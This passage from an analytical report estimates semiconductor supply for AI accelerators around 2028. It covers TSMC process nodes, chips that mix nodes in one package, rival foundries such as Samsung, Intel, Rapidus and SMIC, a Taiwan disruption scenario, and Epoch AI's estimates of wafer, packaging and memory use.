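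Tesla's chips are a special case because the company designs them largely for cars and robots. Samsung has won work on the AI5 and AI6, though Chiam and colleagues report that Tesla is also pursuing both chips with TSMC. According to press reports, the AI6 will use Samsung's 2 nm process.

| Chip | Launch or first shipments | Node | Source for the node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Blackwell | 2024 | 4NP (N5 family) | Chiam and colleagues |
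| Nvidia Rubin | August to October 2026 | N3P | Chiam and colleagues |
| Nvidia Rubin Ultra | 2027 (plan); racks possibly 2028 | 3 nm | DonanımHaber |
| Nvidia Rubin HPC | 2028 (plan) | Probably 3 nm | Inference from the Rubin family |
| Nvidia Feynman | 2028 (plan) | A16, possibly with N3P dies | 魏, 张 |
| AMD MI350X | 2025 | N3 | Chiam and colleagues |
| AMD MI455X | September 2026 | N2 compute dies, N3 for other dies | Chiam and colleagues |
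| AMD MI500 series | 2027 (plan) | 2 nm | AMD, January 2026 |
| Google TPU, seventh generation | 2025 | N3E | Chiam and colleagues |
| Google TPU, eighth generation | 2026 | N3; 2 nm in one press report | Chiam and colleagues; TrendForce |
| Amazon Trainium3 | December 2025; volume in 2026 | N3P | Chiam and colleagues |
| Amazon Trainium4 | Second half of 2027 (plan) | 2 nm | TrendForce |
| Microsoft Maia 200 | January 2026 | 3 nm | Microsoft |
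| Meta MTIA | From 2026 | N3 | Chiam and colleagues |
| OpenAI and Broadcom | Second half of 2026 (plan) | 3 nm | Reuters, February 2025 |
| Tesla AI6 | No firm date | Samsung 2 nm | Press reports |

The 2 nm entries for 2027 belong to AMD, Amazon and possibly Google. Nvidia's products stay on 3 nm until Feynman.

### Packages that mix nodes

The MI455X's row lists two nodes because the chip combines several kinds of die. Tom's Hardware's *AMD takes the wraps off its Instinct MI455X AI accelerator* describes eight compute dies, which do the arithmetic, in two groups of four. Each group sits on a larger base die that holds cache memory and the wiring between the compute dies. AMD joins the layers by hybrid bonding, which fuses the dies' copper contacts without solder. TSMC's CoWoS packaging then connects the two base dies to each other, to two I/O dies that handle traffic in and out of the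 package, and to twelve stacks of HBM.

Chiam and colleagues put the compute dies on N2 and the rest of the logic silicon on N3. This division makes sense because arithmetic circuits gain most from a new node. On-chip memory and the circuits that drive signals off the chip shrink much less with each generation, so moving them to N2 would raise the cost for little benefit. AMD's Venice server CPU takes the same idea further, with compute dies on N2 and I/O dies on a 6 nm process (Morgan 2026, *The Rackscale AI System Roadmaps That AMD Is Using To Chase Money*).

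Splitting the chip also improves yield. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, about 45% of 800 mm² dies would work, compared with 82% of 200 mm² dies. A designer that splits the compute area into small dies can therefore use a new node earlier, while defects are still common, and keep the large dies on a mature node.

Packages that mix nodes complicate any count of "2 nm accelerators". The MI455X does its arithmetic on N2 dies, but it probably uses at least as much N3 silicon as N2 silicon. Four compute dies have to fit on top of each N3 base die, so the base dies must cover roughly as much area as all the compute dies together, and the I/O dies add to the N3 total. A designer that moves to N2 in this way therefore still competes for N3 capacity.

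### The report of a Feynman redesign

In March 2026 Taiwanese media reported that Nvidia was planning a similar mixture of nodes for Feynman because it could not get enough A16 wafers. According to 魏, who cited unnamed people in the industry, Nvidia would keep only the most critical die on A16 and redesign some of the others for N3P. TSMC declined to comment on market rumours or individual customers, and Nvidia had not replied when the article appeared.

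Two other accounts add little support because they probably share a source with 魏. World Journal's *台積電2奈米爆單 傳塞到2028年* makes the claim in nearly the same words as 魏, and TradingPedia credits *Economic Daily News*, which belongs to the same Taiwanese group as World Journal.

Two later reports support the A16 part of the claim but do not mention N3P. In August, 凤凰网's *消息称英伟达下一代 GPU“Feynman”使用台积电A16制程* (2026) relayed a report in the Taiwanese trade newspaper *DIGITIMES* that Feynman would use A16 and make more use of SoIC, TSMC's method for stacking dies vertically. 张 gave much the same account on the same day and added that Nvidia had brought Feynman's production schedule forward.

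A stacked design makes the reported use of N3P more believable, but it weakens the claim that a shortage forced it. AMD stacks N2 dies on N3 ones, and no one has blamed a shortage. Nvidia could have planned from the start to make Feynman's base or I/O dies on N3P, and people in the supply chain could have mistaken this for a retreat. 魏's sources said Feynman was at an early stage, when designs change a great deal.

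The shortage itself is plausible. At the yields assumed earlier for H100-sized dies, the 20,000 A16 wafers a month expected at the end of 2027 would supply about 340,000 packages a month with two A16 dies each, or 680,000 with one. Feynman's die sizes are not public, and early A16 yields may well be lower, but the estimate shows why Nvidia might want to use as little A16 silicon as possible in each package. Competition from other customers is a weaker explanation, because in February 聯合新聞網 relayed a report that Nvidia would be A16's first customer and probably its only one in the early phase. If that is right, any shortage comes from the small size of TSMC's first A16 lines.

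In July, Mujtaba (2026) reported in *Intel Foundry Securing Packaging & Wafer Deal With NVIDIA* that Intel was about to win both packaging and wafer work for Nvidia's Feynman. DonanımHaber notes that neither Nvidia nor TSMC has confirmed the production details.

Feynman will very probably use A16 for its main compute dies. It is plausible but unconfirmed that it will also include N3P dies, and nothing published since March shows that a shortage is the reason for them. Whether Feynman uses N3P matters little for 2028, because the product arrives so late in the year. It matters more for 2029, when using N3P would keep Nvidia, the largest buyer of N3 wafers for AI, buying them.

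### From first production to most shipments

N5 and N3 give the clearest evidence of how long a node takes to dominate accelerator sales. The H100 probably overtook the A100, a 7 nm chip, as the main accelerator on the market during 2023, about three years after N5 entered production.

N3 has taken longer, partly because its first version, N3B, suited almost nobody except Apple. Chiam and colleagues describe N3B as having poor yields and costing too much for the density it offered. N3E, a cheaper version with far fewer EUV layers, was adopted more widely about a year later. Google's seventh-generation TPU and AMD's MI350X brought N3 to accelerators in 2025, but Nvidia stayed on the N5 family.

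In March 2026 Chiam and colleagues still expected Blackwell to outsell Rubin over the year, because Blackwell's platform and supply chain were more mature. Nvidia's results support this forecast. Rubin brought in nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of production shipments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Nvidia reported data centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the same quarter, so Rubin's share was under 19%. With a share that small and no production shipments before August, Rubin cannot have caught up with Blackwell over 2026 as a whole. Its share of units was probably lower still, because newer systems usually cost more.

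Nvidia was still selling Hopper, the generation before Blackwell, four years after announcing the H100. Observer reports that it shipped $2.4 billion of Hopper products to China that quarter.

Rubin's share should now rise quickly. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia calls it the fastest product ramp in the company's history, with large cloud customers bringing systems into service in about a month, half the time Blackwell took. Nvidia expects total revenue of about $130 billion in the quarter that ends in January 2027. If Rubin's revenue doubled to $40 billion in that quarter, it would make up about a third of data centre sales. Another doubling would take it past half in the following quarter. N3 would then account for most of Nvidia's accelerator sales in the first half of 2027, more than four years after the node entered production. Slower growth would delay this to the second half. Across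 all designers, N3 probably reaches a majority a little sooner, since Google and Amazon have already moved most of their new output to it.

| Family | Volume production | First accelerators | First Nvidia accelerator | Most accelerator shipments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N5 | 2020 | 2022 | H100, 2022 | About 2023 |
| N3 | End of 2022 | 2025 | Rubin, August to October 2026 | First half of 2027 (estimate) |
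| N2 | Fourth quarter of 2025 | September 2026 | Feynman, around the end of 2028 | 2029 (estimate) |

If N2 took three years, as N5 did, it would become the main accelerator family at the end of 2028. If it took four years or more, as N3 did, this would not happen until late 2029 or 2030. The shorter delay is the better guide, because N3 started slowly largely because of N3B, its first version. Counted from N3E, N3's delay was a little over three years. AMD is using plain N2 for the MI455X, which suggests that N2's first version has no comparable problem.

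Nvidia's timing gives a similar answer. N5 became the main node for accelerators within about a year of Nvidia's first shipments on it, regardless of what other designers had done before, and N3 is on track to do the same. If Feynman starts selling around the end of 2028, the N2 family should take over during 2029. By both methods, N3 remains the main node for accelerators in 2028 as a whole.

### Reasons to expect a faster shift

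The MI455X is the best evidence against this estimate. AMD began production shipments about eleven months after TSMC started volume production of N2. The same gap was about two years for N5 and more than two for N3. Stacking small compute dies on a base die made on a mature process has removed much of the reason for accelerator designers to wait until phone chip production has reduced a new process's defects, and other designers can copy this approach. If Google and Amazon both adopt 2 nm in the second half of 2027 and AMD releases the MI500 on time, three large lines of accelerators with 2 nm chips could be on sale throughout 2028.

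The shortage of N3 wafers is currently pushing phones, rather than accelerators, towards N2. Chiam and colleagues report that TSMC gives AI customers priority for N3, and that phone and PC designers who miss out may have to extend old products or go straight to N2. Phone makers then use N2 capacity that accelerators might have had. According to TrendForce, Apple alone had reportedly secured more than half of the initial N2 supply.

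The larger obstacle is Nvidia's market share. Suppose Nvidia supplies 60% of the new computing power sold in 2028, nearly all of it on 3 nm, and half of everyone else's output uses 2 nm compute dies. Accelerators with 2 nm dies would then provide 20% of the total. If Nvidia's share fell to 50% and the other designers had moved three quarters of their output to 2 nm, the figure would be about 38%. It would reach half only if Nvidia lost its majority and nearly every other designer stopped selling 3 nm chips, and Amazon is still looking for new Trainium3 customers. A reasonable range for 2028 is therefore a fifth to a little over a third. The 2 nm share of accelerator wafers could be lower, because packages like the MI455X use so much N3 silicon.

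## Samsung, Intel, Rapidus and SMIC as alternatives to TSMC

TSMC's capacity would limit compute in 2028 less if accelerator designers could use another foundry, but very few do so today. According to Semiconductor Engineering, TSMC makes virtually 100% of the logic chips in AI data centres, which leaves memory as the only essential kind of chip that other companies supply.

Broader measures give TSMC a smaller share because they include more kinds of chip. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes that TSMC has 85% to 95% of the world's wafer capacity at 5 nm and below, with 90% as the middle case. This capacity covers phone and PC processors as well as accelerators. The assumption is adapted from analysts' usual figure of 90% for "advanced" nodes, which may include 7 nm. Epoch estimates that TSMC shipped about 976,000 N3 and N5 wafers in the fourth quarter of 2025, so the range leaves 17,000 to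 57,000 wafers a month for all other manufacturers together.

TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) compares foundries by their revenue from all nodes, including old ones. TSMC had 72.5% of the revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 5.9% and China's SMIC 5.4%. Intel isn't in the top ten, since it still makes chips mainly for itself.

Neither measure shows the 2 nm class separately. According to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026), Samsung's and Intel's 2 nm-class processors, the Exynos 2600 for phones and Panther Lake for PCs, were on the market in the first quarter of 2026, about half a year before the first product on TSMC's N2. The table shows where TSMC's rivals stood in early December 2026.

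| Company | Process | Volume production | Reported yield | Customers for AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | SF2 | 2025; Texas in 2027 (plan) | Near 60% (press) | Tesla; others in press reports |
| Intel | 18A | 2025 | About 70% (chief executive) | None named |
| Intel | 18A-P | 2027 (plan) | None reported | One customer, unnamed |
| Rapidus | 2 nm | By March 2028 (plan); AI chips later | None reported | None committed to volume |
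| SMIC | 7 nm class, without EUV | 2023 | None reported | Huawei |

### Samsung

Samsung makes its 2 nm chips in South Korea and is equipping a fab for them in Taylor, Texas. The Taylor fab should start up at the end of 2026 and reach volume production in 2027, according to *삼성전자, 美 테일러 2공장 내달 착공…1.5배 키워 '2나노 승부'*. A second Taylor fab, about one and a half times the size of the first, is due in 2030, too late to add to supply around 2028.

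Tesla is the one AI customer with a public contract. It signed a long-term supply deal with Samsung worth about $16.5 billion in July 2025, and Elon Musk has said that Samsung's fab in Taylor, Texas, will make the AI6 chip. At $20,000 a wafer, the price Epoch uses for TSMC's 3 nm wafers, $16.5 billion would buy 825,000 wafers, or about 11,500 a month over six years. Tesla intends many of these chips for cars and robots, so only some of the wafers would count as data centre compute.

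Reports of Samsung's other customers conflict. 조 (2026), in *퀄컴 놓쳤는데 테일러는 찼다…삼성 2나노, AI칩이 채운다*, describes the first Taylor fab as almost fully booked before it opens, with Tesla's AI5 and AI6, a Broadcom communications chip and AI chips linked to Arm. But Liang (2026), in *Samsung's US 2nm ramp faces no room for error*, still called Broadcom's 2 nm orders "potential" on 20 October. In July Samsung told investors that it had won 2 nm projects from a major cloud company and other AI customers and had begun design work. If these chips need the two to three years that TSMC's customers allow, they will arrive between mid-2028 and mid-2029.

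Nvidia's reported 2 nm work at Samsung is for memory. The News International's *Samsung targets second Texas plant to produce HBM base dies* relays Korean reports that the second Taylor fab will make HBM base dies for AMD and Nvidia, with most of the volume for AMD. Base dies are part of the memory stack, so making them at Samsung would not move any Nvidia GPU production away from TSMC.

Samsung also failed to win back Qualcomm, a large customer, which chose TSMC's 2 nm process for both of its new flagship phone processors even though TSMC is short of capacity.

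### Intel

Intel's 18A has backside power, so on paper it is closer to TSMC's A16 than to N2. Intel makes it at Fab 52 in Arizona, whose maximum capacity is commonly estimated at about 40,000 wafers a month. Output was probably well below that at first, because large parts of the building were still empty when Hardwareluxx visited in 2025 (*Erste Tools in Intels Fab 62 in Arizona*, 2026).

On 18 November 2026, Intel chief executive Lip-Bu Tan announced the first outside customer for the company's 18A process. The deal is for 18A-P, a refined version that entered risk production in June and is due to enter full-scale production in 2027, according to 권 (2026), in *인텔 "1.8나노급 18A-P 공정, 외부 고객사 확보"*. Tan did not name the customer or disclose the size of the order. ABC Money's *Intel Lands First External Customer for Its 18A Chips* (2026) notes that the claim is based on a remark made on stage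 at a conference, with no supporting press release or regulatory filing.

The customer could be an AI company, but nothing public shows that it is. Speculation centres on Apple and Nvidia. An October 2025 report said Intel would make Microsoft's Maia 2 accelerator on 18A or 18A-P, and Intel neither confirmed nor denied it. Microsoft's next announced accelerator, the Maia 200, is made on TSMC's 3 nm process, which counts against the October report unless it was about a later product. The July report that Intel would win wafer orders for Nvidia's Feynman also remains unconfirmed.

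Even with customers, Intel has few wafers to sell them. Hardwareluxx reports that Intel can currently meet only about half the demand for its own products, on both 18A and older processes. James (2026) notes in *Intel's fab roadmap examined* that Intel cancelled fabs in three countries and then ran out of capacity. Its next Arizona fab, Fab 62, should begin operating before the end of 2028, but Intel has not disclosed the fab's capacity or process (Tom's Hardware, *Intel installs production tools at Fab 62 in Arizona*).

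Fab 62 is also a candidate site for 14A, the generation after 18A. Hardwareluxx expects the Ohio site to go straight to 14A, but not before late 2029 or 2030. An accelerator sold in 2028 would need 14A wafers by October 2028, so 14A can contribute almost nothing to supply that year.

### What the reported yields mean for large dies

Samsung's 60% yield figure comes from a DIGITIMES report that 조 cites. Intel's 70% comes from Tan, who said yields had been "horrible" when he took over in March 2025. Neither figure comes with a die size, so they are of little use for estimating accelerator yields.

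Both companies' best-known products on these processes use small dies. If each yield figure refers to a 100 mm² die, the simple yield model used earlier gives about 0.51 defects per square centimetre for Samsung and about 0.36 for Intel. At those defect densities, a 200 mm² die would yield 36% at Samsung and 49% at Intel, and an 800 mm² die would yield 2% and 6%.

Spare circuitry would make some faulty dies usable, and the reference dies may be larger than assumed, which would make the processes better than estimated here. Still, 조's suggestion that a 60% yield prepares Samsung for large AI chips looks premature. At these defect levels, a designer would want to split an accelerator into small compute dies, as AMD does with the MI455X.

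### Rapidus

Rapidus, which Japan's government and companies set up in 2022, has no commercial production yet. It has one fab in Hokkaido, working EUV machines and prototype gate-all-around transistors. In July 2026 it had about 60 potential customers, but none had committed to volume production, according to James's *Rapidus fab roadmap examined*.

Progress since then has been poor. Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Rapidus missed a summer deadline for working SRAM, the on-chip memory in modern processors. Individual transistors had worked a year earlier, but a memory cell needs several transistors wired together, and a processor's cache needs hundreds of millions of cells.

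On 3 December Rapidus delayed production of some chips until the year ending March 2029 or later, while others will still enter production by March 2028, CNA's *Japan's Rapidus delays production start for some cutting-edge chips* reports. ANSA's *Giappone, Rapidus rinvia la produzione di massa dei chip AI al 2028* (2026), citing Nikkei, identifies the delayed group as high-performance AI chips. They are delayed because customers kept adding requirements, which held up the high-performance version of the process design kit, the set of rules and models that lets a customer check whether the foundry can make a design.

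Rapidus could therefore start wafers for AI chips in April 2028 at the earliest, and the first accelerators would go on sale in the last weeks of the year. Even that schedule is optimistic for a company that has never made a chip commercially, so its contribution to 2028's AI compute is best taken as zero.

### SEMI's forecast and capacity outside TSMC

The industry association SEMI (2025) forecast in June 2025 that world capacity at "2nm and below" would grow from less than 200,000 wafers a month in 2025 to over 500,000 in 2028. The estimates already given for TSMC's N2 family in 2028 range from about 200,000 wafers a month on average to 350,000 at the end of the year, which should leave 150,000 to 300,000 for its rivals.

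That is hard to believe. Intel's Fab 52 could supply about 40,000 wafers a month, which leaves at least 110,000 for Samsung and Rapidus. Samsung's foundry revenue from all nodes was $3.26 billion in the second quarter of 2026, which at $20,000 a wafer would pay for only 54,000 wafers a month. Capacity can stand idle, so the comparison isn't proof, but Samsung would have to expand enormously in two years.

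SEMI's figure for 2025, "less than 200,000" wafers a month, suggests an explanation. At the end of that year TSMC had 30,000 to 40,000 wafers a month of N2 capacity, and Intel's Fab 52 was partly empty. If Samsung had as much as TSMC, the total would be no more than 120,000. That fits SEMI's figure, but SEMI also dates 2 nm mass production to 2026, so its 2025 count must include lines that were not yet in mass production. The 2028 count probably includes such lines too, among them TSMC's first A14 fabs and Intel's Fab 62, since SEMI's class extends to 1.4 nm. These lines would not supply accelerators until 2029.

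Counting fabs suggests that companies other than TSMC could make 80,000 to 100,000 2 nm-class wafers a month in 2028, a little under a third of the world's working capacity if TSMC averages 200,000. A TSMC phase reaches 20,000 to 30,000 wafers a month in its first year. If Samsung's Taylor fab did as well, and its Korean lines added the same again, Samsung would have 40,000 to 60,000, and Intel would supply the rest. This estimate is generous because it assumes that Samsung can match TSMC's pace and that Intel fills Fab 52. Most of the wafers would go to Intel's own processors, Samsung's phones and Tesla.

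### Scarcity against the cost of moving

One reason to buy from other foundries is TSMC's capacity shortage. The analyst Ben Bajarin says in Mint's *Intel lands first 18A chip customer, takes on TSMC* that Amazon, Microsoft and Google are struggling to get TSMC capacity for their CPUs, and that it therefore makes sense to buy some elsewhere. Akira Minamikawa of the research firm Omdia says in Khaleej Times' *Japan's $15 billion Rapidus chip bet hinges on winning customers* (2026) that many customers can't get TSMC wafers because their orders are small or low on its priority list.

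Wafer price matters less than availability when accelerator designers choose a foundry. Akimitsu (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence*, an economics paper on supply concentration, that a rise in the price of an upstream input barely changes the cost of the final product, because the input is a small part of that cost. Designers whose accelerators sell for tens of thousands of dollars therefore have little reason to leave TSMC over expensive wafers, but they have a strong reason to leave if they can't get wafers at all.

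Splitting accelerators into several dies also makes it easier to move some production away from TSMC. Creative Strategies' *The GPU Tsunami* predicts that this will benefit Intel and Samsung, because a designer can place one die with a second foundry and leave the rest at TSMC. I/O and base dies are natural candidates for the second foundry.

The main obstacle to switching foundries is time. Each foundry has its own transistors, design rules and ready-made circuits, so moving a chip means redoing much of its physical design, making test wafers and qualifying the result with customers. Getting from first engagement to product takes two to three years, so a designer who turned to Samsung or Intel at the end of 2026 would have chips between the end of 2028 and the end of 2029. Only projects already under way in 2026 can produce chips in volume in 2028.

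A second source also has to provide more than wafers. Creative Strategies lists packaging, memory integration, qualification, delivery timing and an acceptable location, all of which have to come together. Packaging is the hardest of these for accelerators, since Epoch AI estimates that four designers used more than 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity in 2025. Intel has its own packaging method, EMIB, which joins dies through small silicon bridges set into the package. Microsoft became EMIB's first publicly named customer in November 2026, for chips in its Azure infrastructure. EMIB could relieve a shortage of CoWoS even for dies made by TSMC.

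Some customers also fear damaging their relationship with TSMC. One executive, quoted anonymously in the Khaleej Times report, said that if a complete switch to Rapidus failed, the company could not go back to TSMC. That fear applies less to a small trial order, and less to Nvidia or Apple than to a minor customer.

TSMC's rivals are likely to contribute at most a few percent of data centre accelerators outside China in 2028. They could contribute more indirectly. If Apple moved some of its simpler processors to Intel, as press reports in May 2026 suggested it might, or if cloud companies had Intel make their CPUs, TSMC would have more N3 and N2 wafers for accelerators. CPUs and phone chips suit a less mature process better than accelerators do because their dies are smaller.

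### SMIC and Huawei

Chinese designers, by contrast, have little choice of foundry. Export controls keep EUV machines out of China and restrict purchases from TSMC, so Huawei, the country's largest designer of accelerators, depends on SMIC for its Ascend chips.

SMIC makes 7 nm-class chips with older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which need several exposures for each fine layer. Each extra exposure adds chances for a defect. SMIC used this method for Huawei's Kirin 9000S phone processor in 2023. Going below 7 nm this way is possible but slower and more wasteful.

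Huawei is instead trying to increase density by stacking. Its LogicFolding technique joins layers of logic with more than 50 million hybrid bonds and raises transistor density by 53.5% without a newer process, according to the Emirati newspaper *Al Bayan*, citing the *South China Morning Post*. The gain is per unit of the chip's footprint, and the extra transistors still require additional silicon, so stacking does much less to raise the compute SMIC can get from a fixed number of wafers.

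SMIC doesn't publish its 7 nm capacity, but Huawei's phones give a rough minimum. Huawei says it has shipped about 100 million Kirin processors since late 2023, or about 33 million a year. If each die covers 110 mm², a wafer holds about 555 of them. At yields between 50% and 70%, the phones alone would take 7,000 to 10,000 wafers a month.

Accelerators need larger dies. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's main accelerator in 2025, has two dies of roughly 665 mm² each and runs at about four fifths of an H100's speed in 16-bit arithmetic. A wafer holds 76 such dies. If 40% of them work, which is a guess, and packaging succeeds 95% of the time, a wafer yields about 14 accelerators, which match the speed of 11 or 12 H100s. A wafer on TSMC's N5 process would yield 34 H100s under the assumptions used earlier.

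| SMIC wafers a month for Ascend in 2028 (assumed) | H100-equivalents a year |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.4 million |
| 20,000 | 2.8 million |
| 50,000 | 7 million |

Higher yields or better chip designs would raise these results in proportion. The 50,000 wafers a month in the last row would be a large expansion for a company without EUV lithography, but 7 million H100-equivalents a year is less than Google's TPUs already provide. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts Broadcom's TPU shipments at 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of 8 million a year.

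Memory supply may limit Huawei before wafer supply does. At its September 2026 conference, Huawei brought the Ascend 960DT forward to the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned, according to Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026). But it cut the largest 960-generation system from 15,488 chips to 4,096. Experts cited in 三立新聞網's *中國輝達？華為喊AI晶片將提前上市* (2026) see the cut as a sign that production capacity and HBM are both short. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said in November that the industry expects a severe capacity shortage until the middle or second half of 2028, according to Global Times' *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (2026).

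Almost none of this output will reach buyers outside China. Huawei estimates, without giving sales figures, that Ascend now outsells Nvidia in China, and it plans no large-scale exports because it can't meet domestic demand, according to Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc*. Chinese chips therefore add to the world total for 2028 without easing the shortage at TSMC.

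### What a disruption in Taiwan would remove

An earthquake, a blockade or a war that stopped production in Taiwan would cut off nearly all N2 wafers and most N3 wafers. TSMC's main overseas source of N3 will be its second Arizona fab. If it opens on time in the third quarter of 2027 and grows to 20,000 or 30,000 wafers a month by mid-2028, it will average about half that while TSMC starts the wafers for 2028's accelerators, or 5% to 7% of the company's expected N3 capacity. The first Arizona fab would still make N5-family wafers, which could be used for older accelerators.

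Packaging would shrink the remainder further. TSMC does close to 90% of the advanced packaging that accelerators need, by Akimitsu's estimate, and does most of it in Taiwan. Dies from Arizona would have to go to Intel or other packaging firms, which would need time to qualify them.

The loss of new compute in 2028 would depend on when production stopped. If new compute was growing 2.5-fold a year, the rate Epoch has measured since 2024, a halt to both the wafer fabs and the packaging plants on 1 July would remove about 60% of the year's total, because sales are heaviest in the later months. If only the wafer fabs stopped on that date, the packaging plants could keep finishing earlier wafers for about ten weeks, and the loss would be nearer 40%. If both stopped at the start of the year, little would be left beyond Chinese chips, existing stocks and what Arizona and the rival foundries could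 supply.

Existing accelerators outside Taiwan would keep running, but at that growth rate a year's sales make up about 60% of all the compute sold up to then. Without 2028's output, the world would end the year with about 40% of the compute it would otherwise have had. Samsung and Intel could not fill the gap quickly, because they are already short of capacity and chips designed for N3 or N2 would have to be adapted to their processes.

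## How much advanced capacity AI chips used in 2024 and 2025

With so little supply outside TSMC, the compute that designers can add by 2028 depends on how much of TSMC's output AI chips can take from other products. Epoch AI estimated how much they took in each quarter of 2024 and 2025 for the four largest accelerator designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon). In 2025 they used about 90% of the world's HBM and 87% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity, but only about 10% of the 3 to 5 nm logic wafers.

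### Estimating the supply

TSMC publishes its total wafer shipments and each node's share of wafer revenue every quarter, but not the number of wafers from each node. Epoch calculates that number by dividing each node's revenue by estimated prices of $20,000 for a 3 nm wafer (range $17,000 to $22,000) and $17,500 for a 5 nm wafer. TSMC's 3 nm revenue of $8.01 billion in the fourth quarter of 2025 implies about 400,000 wafers, or 445,000 worldwide if TSMC has 90% of world capacity, as Epoch assumes. The same method gives 3.83 million 3 nm and 5 nm wafers combined for 2025, up from 2.5 million in 2024.

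The price is the weakest part of this calculation. Epoch's counts of TSMC's 3 nm shipments are 4% to 13% higher than SemiAnalysis's in every quarter of 2025.

| Quarter of 2025 | TSMC's 3 nm revenue | Wafers, Epoch | Wafers, SemiAnalysis | Price that would give SemiAnalysis's count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.87 billion | 244,000 | 215,000 | $22,700 |
| Second | $6.03 billion | 302,000 | 285,000 | $21,200 |
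| Third | $6.64 billion | 332,000 | 300,000 | $22,100 |
| Fourth | $8.01 billion | 400,000 | 385,000 | $20,800 |

In two of the four quarters, the price in the last column is above the top of Epoch's range. Epoch suggests that the gap arises because it uses a fixed price, while the real average changes with the mix of N3 versions and customers.

SemiAnalysis's counts are probably more accurate than Epoch's. Epoch's fourth-quarter count works out to 133,000 wafers a month, slightly more than the 120,000 to 130,000 that press reports gave as N3's capacity at the end of the year. The wafers shipped that quarter also entered the fab months earlier, when capacity was smaller. Using SemiAnalysis's counts would barely change AI's share, since removing about 100,000 wafers from a world supply of 3.83 million raises a 10% share to 10.3%.

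For CoWoS, Epoch takes analysts' estimates of monthly capacity at the end of each year and assumes steady growth in between. It measures HBM in dollars. Micron put the world market at about $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025, and Epoch spreads these totals over the quarters using the memory makers' revenue and market shares.

### Estimating what AI chips used

Epoch estimates demand from chip sales, which it infers largely from company revenue. Because wafers are finished ten weeks before the chips are sold, it assigns about 77% of the wafers used for a quarter's sales to the previous quarter. For packaging and memory, the lag is eight weeks and the share is two thirds.

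Sales figures also exclude chips that designers have made but not sold. Nvidia's accounts showed $21.4 billion of inventory in January 2026. Epoch assigns 70% to 80% of it to GPUs, in line with their share of Nvidia's revenue, and divides by the production cost of each chip, such as $3,480 for an H200. After the United States restricted exports of the H20, Nvidia's chip for the Chinese market, in April 2025, Nvidia wrote down $1.9 billion of H20 stock. Epoch's cost estimate puts that at 600,000 to 700,000 chips, which matches independent reports and so supports the method.

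Google and Amazon leave manufacturing to outside partners, so their balance sheets don't show unfinished or unsold chips. Epoch instead projects their sales for early 2026, using Amazon's growth during 2025 and a revenue forecast from Broadcom, Google's partner on the TPU. It doesn't count memory that the partners had already bought, so its figures for both companies are probably too low.

Epoch AI converts the chips to wafers with the formula from the first section. Yields, prices and die counts are uncertain, so it gives each a range and runs the calculation 10,000 times with randomly drawn values. According to its *FAQ*, the published ranges cover 90% of the results. Epoch AI says an earlier version of the analysis drew each input independently. Independent errors tend to cancel out, so this method makes the ranges too narrow if several inputs are wrong in the same direction.

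### The results and their different editions

| Component | Nvidia, 2024 | Nvidia, 2025 | Google, AMD and Amazon, 2025 | All four, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM, by value | 46% | 69% | 21% | 90% |
| CoWoS capacity | 53% | 59% | 28% | 87% |
| 3 to 5 nm logic wafers | 5.4% | 7.4% | About 3% | 10% |

These figures come from Epoch AI's detailed methodology, which also gives the four designers' share of logic in 2024 as 7.1%. Epoch AI's 8 May 2026 announcement of the data gave about 11% for 2024 and 2025, without separating the years. An undated Epoch AI analysis gives about 12% for 2025, and more than 90% for both HBM and CoWoS.

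The 10% and 12% figures represent almost the same number of wafers. The 12% figure is based on a 16-week lag between logic wafers and sales, which matches 2025's chips with wafers from September 2024 to August 2025, when output was lower. Twelve percent of those 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers is about 400,000, and 10% of the full-year supply is about 380,000. The 10-week lag is the better match because TSMC counts wafers in its revenue when they ship.

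As of 26 November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* went only as far as the fourth quarter of 2025, although Epoch had updated its chip sales data two days earlier.

Other analysts' estimates support the packaging and memory figures. JPMorgan put AMD's CoWoS use in 2025 at 52,000 wafers, against Epoch's 55,000, and TrendForce put Nvidia's share of HBM at 68%, against Epoch's 69%. Epoch does not make a similar comparison for the logic share, but TSMC's accounts allow a rough one.

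TSMC said in January 2026 that AI accelerators brought in a high-teens percentage of its 2025 revenue, or roughly $21–23 billion. Epoch estimates $15.3 billion for the four designers it tracks, with $7.0 billion for logic and $8.3 billion for packaging. Packaging may account for some of the difference, since it earned TSMC slightly over 10% of its revenue. If all of that came from AI chips, $8–11 billion would remain for wafers, enough to buy 12% to 16% of world supply at $17,500 each. If Epoch's packaging figure is right, the wafer share rises to between 19% and 22%. Both estimates can be correct, because TSMC's category presumably includes designers that Epoch doesn't track. But AI accelerators as a whole probably used more than 10% of world supply.

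AI chips' share of output also differed greatly between nodes. Nvidia's GPUs, Amazon's Trainium2 and Google's sixth-generation TPU all used the N5 family, and Nvidia alone took about 12% of that family's output. Even if every wafer the other three designers used had been N3, they would have taken only about 7% of N3 output. Epoch thinks Apple alone probably used more N3 wafers than all four designers combined.

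### Packaging was the tightest input, then memory

In late 2024, packaging was the main limit on accelerator production. Epoch estimates that the four designers used 98% of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity in the fourth quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025. TSMC then expanded capacity quickly, and their share stayed between 83% and 86% for the rest of 2025. The shortage lasted longer for CoWoS-L, the version that Blackwell's multi-die package needs, than for the simpler CoWoS-S. The 99% figure is uncertain because it assumes that capacity grew steadily between two year-end estimates, but TSMC also said at the time that CoWoS was sold out.

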